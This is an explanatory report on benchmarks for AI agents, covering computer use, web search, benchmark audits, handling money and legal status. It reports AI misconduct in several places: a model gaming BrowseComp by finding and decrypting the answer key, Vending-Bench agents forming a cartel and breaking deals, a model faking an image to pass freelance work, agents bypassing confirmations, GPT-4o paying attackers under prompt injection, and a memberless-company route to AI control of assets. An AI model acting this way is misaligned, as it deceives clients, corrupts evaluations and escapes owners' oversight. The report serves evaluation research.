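| OSWorld, 2024 | People | 72.4% | – |
| OSWorld, 2024 | Best model | 12.2% | 15 |
| OSWorld-Verified, August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 500 |

On Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the best complete system, which combines models with other software, reached 90.2%. Agents have improved a great deal, but part of the rise from 12% comes from corrected tasks and a step limit of 100 instead of 15. The human figure comes from the uncorrected tasks, and people would probably do better on the corrected ones too, so the table doesn't show that Fable 5 is better than people at using a computer.

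### Longer jobs on the same kind of computer

A typical task in the original OSWorld test takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to claim back an employee's travel expenses. It reads the company's guide, takes amounts from messy receipts, checks them against emails and bank records, and finds the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency, which the agent should raise with the user before submitting the claim. A language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts.

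Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completes only 20.6% of these longer jobs. GPT-5.5 scores 78.7% on the older test, according to a table from R&D World (2026), and completes 13.0% of the longer jobs. The older test's scores put these two models in the right order but are a very misleading guide to how much work they can finish.

The scoring rule makes an equally large difference. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, and an agent can receive a partial score for the checkpoints it passes or a strict score that counts only fully completed tasks. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, independent of the others, its partial score would be 95% but it would finish only about a quarter of its tasks (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25). Real checkpoints are far from independent. Opus 4.8 has a partial score of 54.8% and would almost never finish a task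 if its failures were spread randomly across checkpoints, so it must be getting some tasks entirely right and others mostly wrong.

Newer models do better, but their published scores are easy to misread. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes a task. This figure is not directly comparable with the 20.6% for Opus 4.8, because the leaderboard kept by Steel.dev lists it as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. The same leaderboard gives Claude Fable 5.1 a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7%, from a run in which Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading. An agent from the company Simular is about five points behind on the partial score, at 73.0%, but about 13 points behind on the strict score, at 28.25%.

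*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to losing track of the job rather than to clumsy clicking or poor code. Agents dropped requirements stated at the start, missed messages that arrived later, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. Every model studied spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from and repairing mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes.

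Task length only partly explains what agents find difficult. Of the tasks that take people under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. On one booking website, a pop-up advert keeps moving, so the close button has moved by the time the model chooses where to click. People handle this easily. Because of this delay, a time horizon measured on programming tasks is a poor guide to how an agent will cope with an awkward website.

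### Live websites and simulated customers

OSWorld 2.0 uses its own copies of email, banking and other services because real websites change their layout and block automated visitors. WebVoyager is more realistic but is exposed to those problems. According to *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025), it sets tasks on 15 real websites, and a language model judges from screenshots whether the agent succeeded.

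A fixed answer key would soon be wrong on sites where prices and stock change daily, so it is reasonable to use a model as the judge. But the model could approve a booking for the wrong day if the date had scrolled out of view. WebVoyager's original agent scored about 59% in early 2024, and OpenAI reported 87% for its own agent a year later.

An agent can also fail a web task because it can't access the site, however skilled it is. In the same paper's runs of Multimodal-Mind2Web, another test built from real websites, the testers skip any task whose site is unavailable. This measures skill more fairly, but the organiser still has no room if the venue's site blocks the agent.

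τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, tests how well an agent uses tools while dealing with a customer. A language model plays the customer, who might want to change a flight and reveals the details only as the conversation goes on. The agent has a set of company rules and tools for reading and changing the airline's database. At the end, a program compares the database with what it should contain.

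In 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks in τ-bench. Its successor, τ²-bench, also lets the customer take actions, such as changing a setting on a faulty phone. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench, so that part of the test is saturated.

Real customers are harder to simulate than databases. A simulated customer always has a definite request and usually answers the question it is asked, but an agent booking a venue may have to deal with a manager who replies to half of an email and is annoyed about last year's party.

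### Questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

Tests of information skills need questions that require searching but have answers a program can mark. GAIA, which Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues published in 2023, has 466 questions with one short answer each, such as a name or a number. One question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. The questions are hard because of the number of steps and tools involved. An agent may have to find a page, open a spreadsheet, read a picture and do some arithmetic. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%. By September 2025, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored about 75% on a leaderboard run by researchers at Princeton.

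BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find by searching. The question writers chose an answer first and then wrote a question that led to it. A writer might start with a concert hall, then ask for the hall that opened in the 1930s, stands on the site of a printing works and has a director who once taught in Leeds. Checking a suggested hall takes three quick searches, but finding the right one could mean going through hundreds. Writers also confirmed that a few simple searches didn't bring up the answer and that the models of the time couldn't find it.

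People gave up on about 71% of these questions after two hours of trying and answered 86% of the rest correctly, for an overall score of about 25%. GPT-4o with web access scored 1.9%, while OpenAI's Deep Research agent scored 51.5%. In June 2026, R&D World listed GPT-5.5 at 84.4% and Mythos 5 at 88.0%, or 93.3% with several agents working together.

A model that beats people on BrowseComp isn't necessarily a better researcher. Much of its advantage is stamina, because it can go through hundreds of pages when a person would get bored. Stamina is useful, since the venue agent could check every hall in a city while the organiser would stop after six, but it is only one part of acquiring information.

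### Finding a fact, judging a source and knowing when to stop

Both tests measure whether an agent can find a fact. They measure its judgement of sources only indirectly, when trusting a bad page leads to a wrong answer. In BrowseComp, an agent can rely less on that judgement by checking each candidate answer against all the conditions in the question. Ordinary searches rarely allow this check. If a reviewer on one website calls a venue quiet and a reviewer on another complains about the nightclub next door, the agent has to work out which reviewer visited, or whether the venue paid for the praise.

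Neither test gives an agent much reason to stop without an answer. Every question has one, so an agent is never right to say that none exists, and a wild guess scores no worse than giving up. The organiser's request might have no solution, because every room for forty people under £800 could be taken that evening. A good assistant would search for a reasonable time, report that it found nothing suitable and suggest another date. An agent tuned to do well on BrowseComp might keep searching, or book something that almost fits.

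The BrowseComp study provides some evidence on this point. When asked how confident they were, models with web access tended to be more overconfident than those without it. Finding a page that seems to match may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

OSWorld's impossible tasks come closer to testing whether an agent stops when it should, and OSWorld 2.0 tests whether it asks the user when it needs to. On the tasks that require asking the user a question, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0%, against 43.1% for GPT-5.5. There are only six such tasks, so the difference may be due to chance. A better test of information skills would mix solvable and unsolvable questions, include some unreliable sources, and penalize confident mistakes.

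### Audits of the tests

High scores mean less if the test passes bad work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined this problem in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which provides a checklist for benchmark builders. The checklist mainly requires that an agent can solve a task only if it has the skill being tested, and that it passes only if it has solved the task.

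Popular benchmarks have passed agents that did nothing or gave a wrong answer. In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so the database should stay unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. In WebArena, a test on imitation websites, the scoring accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes" for a journey time, although the right answer was 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues estimated that such faults could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

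An agent can also look up a test's published answers instead of working them out. In March 2026 Anthropic described two BrowseComp questions on which Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it might be taking a test, identified which one, and found and decrypted the answer key. This took considerable skill at using information, but not the skill the questions were meant to measure. Two questions out of 1,266 make almost no difference to a score, but any test run on the open web has this weakness, and more capable agents will be better at exploiting it.

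To check how far familiarity raises a score, Epoch AI tested models on *Slay the Spire*, a video game that is nearly a decade old, and on its sequel, which came out in 2026 and which models know less about. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the good results on the newer game suggest the models weren't relying only on what they had read about the old one. Epoch also reviews other organisations' benchmarks. In October it judged one sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

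Even a test with sound scoring may leave out what a particular user needs. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses research on public administration to set criteria that benchmarks should meet to be useful to government bodies. The tasks should be realistic examples of work that public bodies do, and they should depend on one another as the steps of a real process do. They should also cover the whole process, because reviews of past failures, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, often blame too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. The results should include cost and fairness, meaning how performance differs between groups of people.

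Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to check more than 1,300 papers against these criteria, and none met all of them. About 21% reported cost, 2% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both.

The model's labels were unreliable on some criteria. It labelled 27% of a sample as process-based, whereas the human experts accepted only 9%. This makes the main finding safer, because no benchmark met all the criteria even with the looser labels. The model was stricter than the experts on relevance to the public sector, so it may have missed a few suitable papers. This probably matters little, since the rule on cost and fairness already excludes all but one.

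A benchmark may not need to meet every criterion on the list. A tax office can learn something useful from a test of spreadsheet skills even if the test doesn't measure fairness, and Rystrøm and colleagues accept that general tests can measure abilities that governments need. They use the criteria to judge how informative a benchmark is, which seems more sensible than using them as a pass mark.

Any buyer has a strong reason to want cost reported. OSWorld 2.0 reports a cost per attempt of about $72 for Claude Opus 4.8 and about $25 for GPT-5.5. Dividing by their success rates gives roughly $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8 and $200 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 is cheaper per completed task despite its lower score. Neither figure includes the wages of whoever checks which attempts succeeded.

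### How benchmark builders respond

Builders can fix many of these faults, and OSWorld 2.0 shows how much work that takes. A coding agent first writes tests of the scoring rules. Two people then complete each task independently to confirm that it is possible and that the rules reward the right outcome. Finally, several strong agents attempt the task, and the builders check the records for undeserved passes. For example, one task requires the shortest walking route, but the script checks only the stops along the way, so a driving route would pass. The builders also look for correct work that the script would reject because of harmless formatting differences. A language model decides only about 12% of the total score, always by answering yes-or-no questions.

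Test builders also have a good reason to use artificial environments, because tracking progress requires websites that stay the same from one test to the next. A saturated test has served its purpose if it prompts people to build a harder one, as OSWorld did.

These replies address scoring better than they address task selection. A small group of trained annotators created about 90% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, learning about unfamiliar jobs from tutorials, online discussions and the software itself. Interviews with people who do the jobs led to good tasks but cost too much to use widely. The builders describe the results as diagnostic, not comprehensive, which is about the most the method can support.

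### Test scores and real work

Epoch AI compared benchmark performance with real work more directly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would have. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

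Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. Hong and colleagues still count these tasks as failed, because a manager would have sent every piece of work back. The models may have met the easiest standards first, so 65% does not mean that they are two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six other models also failed to meet the standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index.

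GAIA and BrowseComp don't test for failures of this kind. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the blanks as an important discovery about the models it was studying. It could collect information but misjudged what that information was evidence of. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. The models were better at coding and data analysis, where tasks are clearly defined.

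Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark results look more impressive than AI's performance in ordinary use. Benchmark builders often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do, not by what people can do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically for the tests.

The evidence is limited because the trial covered eleven tasks at one research organisation, and Epoch's staff chose both the tasks and the standards. The trial may also make progress look slower than it is. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average on the remaining tasks could stay at 65% while agents take over more of the work. Another test measures the share of real freelance projects that agents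 complete to a client's standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result was 2.5% when the test came out, and Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, reports that Anthropic has since measured 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Test scores carry over to ordinary use, but unevenly. They are most useful for short, well-defined jobs and for comparing models from different generations. An events team that wants to know whether the venue agent can run a whole event would learn more by giving it last year's events, with the original emails, and having an experienced organiser mark the results than from test scores.

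### What each skill adds to risk

An agent that is skilled with software can change more things. If it can read a screen and use a mouse, it can operate any program its user has logged in to, without a special connection to each one. The venue agent, which can fill in a booking form, could edit the company's payroll just as easily.

Agents also caused side effects that a score for finished work can miss. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site without noticing that a file contained a secret access key. Another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio to a computer with only about 398 megabytes free and filled the disk. In 216 attempts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface about a third of the time, for example by extracting data directly from a program's hidden records. Such shortcuts can be harmless and efficient, but they can also skip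 warnings or confirmations that the software's designers added to prevent mistakes.

Information skills add risk. The agent may see private material, such as a guest's note about a wheelchair or a colleague's salary, and pass it on to somebody who shouldn't have it. It also reads text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. Greater skill at searching can be dangerous even when every page is public, because the method that identifies a concert hall from three scattered clues could also identify an anonymous blogger or find the home address of someone who has moved to escape a violent partner.

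Strict scores, which count an expenses claim with one wrong field as a failure, matter to an employer but can understate these risks. An agent that stops halfway through a job also fails, but it may already have sent the emails, copied the files or published the key.

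## Whether handling money is a skill or a permission

The venue agent can fill in booking forms, but it needs money when it reaches the payment page. Handling money means earning it by getting somebody to pay for work or goods, spending it by choosing what to buy and completing the purchase, and holding it, which includes managing it so that, for example, the account has enough left for next week's bills. All three take some skill, but they also require things that only other people can grant, such as a card or a bank account. Researchers disagree about whether agents are limited more by a lack of skill or a lack of access.

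### A test with $100,000

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft AI, proposed a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In Suleyman's test, an AI is given $100,000 to turn into $1 million. The steps, according to Fortune (2023), are to devise a product, plan an online business, find manufacturers and put the item on sale. The AI has "a few months" to do this, according to Analytics India Magazine.

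The test needs no answer key and requires many skills at once, but the dollar total also reflects luck. An agent that staked everything on a bet with a 10% chance of paying tenfold would pass one time in ten without any business skill, and repeating the test to rule out luck would cost $100,000 each time. An agent could also pass by fraud, though Suleyman's January 2026 restatement requires the AI to make the money legally, as Agarwal reported in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026).

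Under Suleyman's original proposal, a person would still have to open the bank account and sign the documents, so the test measures the agent's skill after someone has given it access.

### A simulated vending machine

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs built a much cheaper test that anyone can repeat. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock from suppliers by email and sets the prices. A program calculates each day's sales from factors such as price, season and weather. The score is the agent's net worth, meaning its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each decision is simple, but it is hard to keep making sensible ones for months.

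| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| A person (one attempt) | $844 | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with less than it started with. In another run, Claude wrongly treated the business as closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model's context window (the text it can read at once) filling up, so a simple shortage of memory doesn't explain them. The human baseline is weak because one person's single session shows little about what an experienced shopkeeper could do.

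The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000, though no person has achieved this. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism. In August 2026, three newer models ran competing machines, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, as Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the others, because competitors take one another's customers.

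Extra computing effort doesn't necessarily help. Claude Fable 5 did best at "high" effort rather than the maximum setting, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Some agents also behaved badly in pursuit of profit. In the August competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 4.6 had earlier formed a cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a step back towards the deceptive behaviour of earlier models, after Opus 4.8 had improved. A dollar earned by breaking a promise adds as much to the bank balance as a dollar earned by sensible pricing, so the score mixes capability with propensity.

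A final balance also shows little about why an agent did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026) reviews newer tests in which agents run online shops or a supermarket. Some of these tests trace gains and losses to particular actions, which would help a buyer tell an agent that chooses bad stock from one that chooses good stock but forgets to reorder it.

### Real shops

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Its net worth fell from about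 $1,000 to under $800 in roughly a month.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and improved the scaffold, adding a customer database and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. By the end of 2025 the business was mostly profitable, but the agent's judgement remained patchy. It was willing to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until somebody pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

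Customers who try to cheat the agent make the job much harder. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an agent running a machine in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Mona, the agent that runs the café in Stockholm, started with a budget, full authority over operations and a lease signed by Andon Labs, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in about a month the café made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

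Part of the spending went on setting up, so these totals don't show that the café was losing money every week. The ordering mistakes are harder to excuse. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days didn't order bread in time. An Andon Labs staff member suggested that the agent lost track of old orders once they dropped out of its context window. If so, a simple list of past orders in the scaffold might prevent many of the mistakes.

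Luna, the agent with the shop in San Francisco, may have started with $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test. That figure comes from a podcast page, *World's first AI store manager*, which also says Luna signed the lease. However, Keegan (2026), in *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, reports that Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and then handed the shop over to Luna. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna also dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of a policy it had written, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

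Andon Labs gave both agents far more access than most owners would, so a lack of permission can't explain the gloves or the forgotten policy. The losses are weaker evidence of poor skill, because new shops often lose money under human managers too, and nobody ran a matching shop with a person in charge.

### Earning from freelance work

Freelance projects test earning more directly, because a client has already priced each one. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) uses 1,488 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients paid $1 million in total. If nobody took a job, the client usually had to offer more, so the price partly reflects difficulty.

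About half the jobs are coding tasks, from a $50 repair to a $32,000 new feature. Engineers wrote tests that operate the finished software as a user would, and the agent "earns" the full price only if its work passes. In the other jobs, the agent chooses the best of several proposals and earns the price if its choice matches the original manager's. These management tasks account for more than half of the money, even though an agent can choose correctly by guessing.

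When the benchmark launched, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing jobs worth about $400,000. It passed 26% of the coding tasks in a public subset. By November 2025, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed about 80% of coding tasks. All the jobs came from one company's software, so the results show little about other kinds of freelance work.

The Remote Labor Index is much broader, with 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 358 freelancers supplied the original instructions, input files and finished work, along with the time each project took and its price. The projects are worth $143,991 together, and the median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours. Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score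 is the share of projects that pass.

| When | Best result | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the October figure from Scale Labs and the November one from Anthropic's comparisons. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%, because export controls had interrupted testing after 218 projects.

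Better elicitation explains part of the rise. Agents could originally spend up to $30 on each project. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with 24 hours, professional software and a second agent to criticise the work. These changes make the index a better guide to what agents can do now, but its rise overstates how much the models alone improved.

Human judges are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched people's overall verdict on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. Judging the work properly requires opening it in specialised software, which is also hard for agents. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid, so an agent's earnings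 could exceed the value of its work.

The index can also be used to estimate when freelance work would become profitable for an agent. The average project is worth about $600. If every attempt cost $150 and clients paid only for acceptable work, an agent would break even at a success rate of 25%. Fable 5 would lose money at that cost, whereas an agent that succeeded 41.3% of the time would make nearly $100 per attempt. These estimates assume that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, and that clients keep paying human prices. The second assumption is doubtful, because prices would probably fall if thousands of agents offered the same service.

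Besides doing the work, earning money can involve finding customers, negotiating fees and chasing late payments, but the index tests none of these. It also excludes projects that need direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to track real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that agents could take over whole professions.

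### Choosing among offers

An agent that has money can still spend it badly. In November 2025, Microsoft released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. A customer agent might look for a restaurant with outdoor seating that served particular dishes. It searched for businesses, messaged them and paid for one of their offers. The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. A room worth £800 to the organiser and bought for £750 would score £50, while an unsuitable room at that price would score minus £750.

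The best models came close to the highest possible score when the search results were ideal, but did much worse when the searches were more realistic. More choice did not help, because most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found. They also tended to accept the first offer. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. The venue agent might therefore book a mediocre hall whose manager replies in seconds, and never consider a better one whose manager replies the next morning.

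Some business agents tried to manipulate customer agents with false credentials or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks, but GPT-4o sent every payment to the attackers under strong prompt injection. Every customer agent had permission to pay, so the differences between them came from skill. Those models are now old, and newer ones may choose better.

### How a payment protocol proves permission

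When an agent pays, the shop and the bank need evidence that its user agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025 with support from more than 60 organisations, uses signed digital records called mandates. In its original version, the venue booking would work like this:

1. The organiser signs an "intent mandate" on a phone. It asks for a room for forty on a Thursday in March, for at most £800, with a refundable deposit, and expires on Friday.
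2. The agent finds a room, and the venue signs an exact offer of £750, with £150 due now.
3. If the organiser is available, the phone displays the offer and the organiser signs it, which creates a "cart mandate". Otherwise the agent can accept an offer that meets the conditions in the intent mandate.
4. A "payment mandate" tells the bank and the card network that an agent is involved and whether a person approved the final offer. The bank can accept the payment, refuse it or ask for another check.

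The signatures make the records hard to forge. The phone stores a secret key and uses it to calculate a code from the text of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key. If the agent changed £150 to £1,500, the check would fail.

A mandate can limit the price, the sellers and the time allowed, and can require the purchase to be refundable. But it proves only that the user gave permission. A dishonest venue could still persuade the agent to accept a bad room at £799, and the signed record would make it harder for the organiser to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Conditions in ordinary language are also hard to enforce, because a bank can compare prices but can't tell whether a room is suitable for a guest in a wheelchair.

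### Skill, banks and identity checks

Researchers who treat earning as a key warning sign argue that money can buy most of what an agent lacks, including human help and computing power. An agent that made a steady profit by itself would no longer need someone else to pay its bills. The original Vending-Bench paper describes acquiring capital as a "dual-use" capability, useful for honest or dangerous purposes, and tests of self-replication include it for similar reasons.

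The opposing view is that banks and identity checks limit what agents can do with money, however skilled the agents are. Banks have to verify who their customers are, and freelance sites and landlords often do the same. Andon Labs had to sign the leases before its agents could run anything. Muse could buy far more once it had Stripe's wallet. If access is the limit, a rising score on the Remote Labor Index is weak evidence of how much money agents will control, and regulators would do better to watch the payment companies.

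Vending-Bench is hard to reconcile with the view that handling money is purely a matter of permission. Its agents all have the same access, yet some lose money while others end with thousands of dollars. Getting past identity checks is also partly a matter of skill. Models struggled to do so in UK AISI's 2025 replication tests, which suggests that more skilful models might succeed. An agent can also hold cryptocurrency without a bank, or use an account that a person lends it.

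Spending, earning and holding money depend on skill and access to different degrees. When an agent spends money, access determines whether it can buy anything and how much it can lose, while skill determines whether the purchase is any good. Lack of skill was the clearest limit on earning in 2025, when the best agent completed only one freelance project in forty. Fable 5.2 completes about two in five, so access to clients and accounts probably matters more now. Holding money safely requires access to an account, and managing it well requires skills that Mona and Luna lacked. Whether an agent could legally own the money is a separate question.

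Researchers could test both explanations by running the same kind of shop with an older and a newer model, giving each model either tight or generous permissions. If the newer model made much more money under both sets of permissions, skill would be the main limit. If profits rose only with more generous permissions, permissions would be. Recording whether each failed sale or purchase was due to a refusal or a bad decision would show more precisely what limited the models.

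Evidence from outside the laboratory would also help. If scores on earning tests kept rising while agents without a human sponsor still controlled almost no money, that would support the view that banks are the main barrier. If such agents began to accumulate large sums, that would show the barrier was failing.

### Fraud, hired help and computing power

Identity checks on agents give little protection against fraud, because the criminal can supply the account. The agent's skill then affects how many victims it can deal with and how convincing it is. Limits on the victim's side are more useful, because a single-use card or a narrow mandate restricts what a dishonest seller can take even if the seller completely deceives the buyer's agent.

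An agent can hire people without being profitable. Mona recruited staff while it was wasting money on gloves, and according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents that ran the company's seven vending machines could pay it for physical tasks. An agent with a few thousand dollars and no talent for business could still pay a courier to deliver something dangerous. A warning system triggered only when agents earn money would miss this, because an agent can spend a budget that someone gives it.

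Computing power is a recurring expense if an agent needs it continuously. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each AI chip, the $16,000 that Mona spent would rent a server with eight chips for about four weeks. An agent could get that much once from a stolen card or a careless owner, but to keep many copies running for years, it would need a steady income or new people to steal from.

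## Whether legal status belongs on a list of capabilities

Andon Labs signed the lease for the café that Mona, an AI agent, runs in Stockholm. Mona couldn't become the tenant by getting more skilled, because a tenant has to be a legal person, someone or something that can hold rights and duties in its own name. People and companies qualify, but AI agents don't.

Legislatures and courts confer legal status, so testers can't discover it by examining an agent. Two identical copies of the venue agent could have different legal status in two countries. Yet status affects what an agent can do. If the venue agent owned its bank balance, it could keep spending after the organiser lost interest in it. If it could sue, it could recover a deposit without anyone's help.

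### Five parts of legal status

| Part | What it would let the venue agent do | What happens now |
|---|---|---|
| Making binding contracts | Become a party to the hire agreement | The agreement binds the organiser |
| Owning property | Keep money in its own name | It spends the organiser's money |
| Suing and being sued | Take the venue to court over a cancelled booking | The organiser sues, or the venue sues the organiser |
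| Bearing liability | Pay for damage out of its own assets | A person or company pays, if anybody does |
| Having a verifiable identity | Prove to the venue which agent it is | It can use a certificate or registration number, if somebody issues one |

The law can grant some parts of legal status without the others. In many countries a child can own a house but can back out of most contracts. In shipping law, a creditor can bring a claim against a ship itself and have a court sell it, although the ship can't own anything or sue anybody. A legislature could likewise give AI agents a registered identity and nothing else. Making them liable without letting them own property would achieve little, since a claimant who won would have nothing to collect.

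### What agents can do without personhood

Agents can already form contracts for people. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person has looked at the terms. If the venue also uses an agent, the two programs can agree on £750 for the room, and the contract binds the organiser and the venue.

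The Act's rule about mistakes mainly protects people who deal with somebody else's program. A customer who types 400 guests instead of 40 can sometimes cancel if the program gave no chance to correct the error, but the rule doesn't cover an organiser whose own agent orders 400 dinners.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others, to analyse what can go wrong between a user and an AI agent. The agent may have information about its own conduct that the user lacks, exceed its authority, serve somebody else's interests, or pass work to other agents. Kolt's example is the instruction in Suleyman's $1 million test, which doesn't specify whether the agent may use any website or when it should check with the user.

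The law fills many of these gaps for human agents. If an assistant with an £800 limit agrees to pay £1,500, the organiser may still have to pay if the organiser's own conduct led the venue to believe the assistant could agree to that price. Courts could apply the same rule to software without deciding whether the software is a person. But the standard American definition of agency that Kolt quotes describes one person agreeing to act for another, so it doesn't cover AI agents, and the rules apply to them only by analogy.

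An employer's usual remedies are to offer an assistant a bonus, check the assistant's work or sue for disloyalty. Kolt argues that such incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents that make huge numbers of decisions very quickly, and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

Companies offer a way to get closer to full legal status. In articles published from 2014 onwards, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already let software control a company that has no members (the owners of a limited liability company). The method has four steps:

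1. A person forms a limited liability company and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions.
3. The person transfers money or other assets to the company.
4. The person withdraws, leaving a company with no members.

If the company survives the last step, the program in effect controls something that can own property, make contracts and sue. Critics such as Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would accept this reading, because legislatures wrote these statutes for companies with people behind them, and the statutes often dissolve a company that goes too long without members. Bayern replied that an operating agreement can change some of the default rules.

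The dispute may matter less than it seems, because an agent would have almost as much practical power over a company with one member who signs whatever the agent drafts as over a company with no members. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human beings, but it can't easily make them use their own judgment.

### The case for giving agents a status of their own

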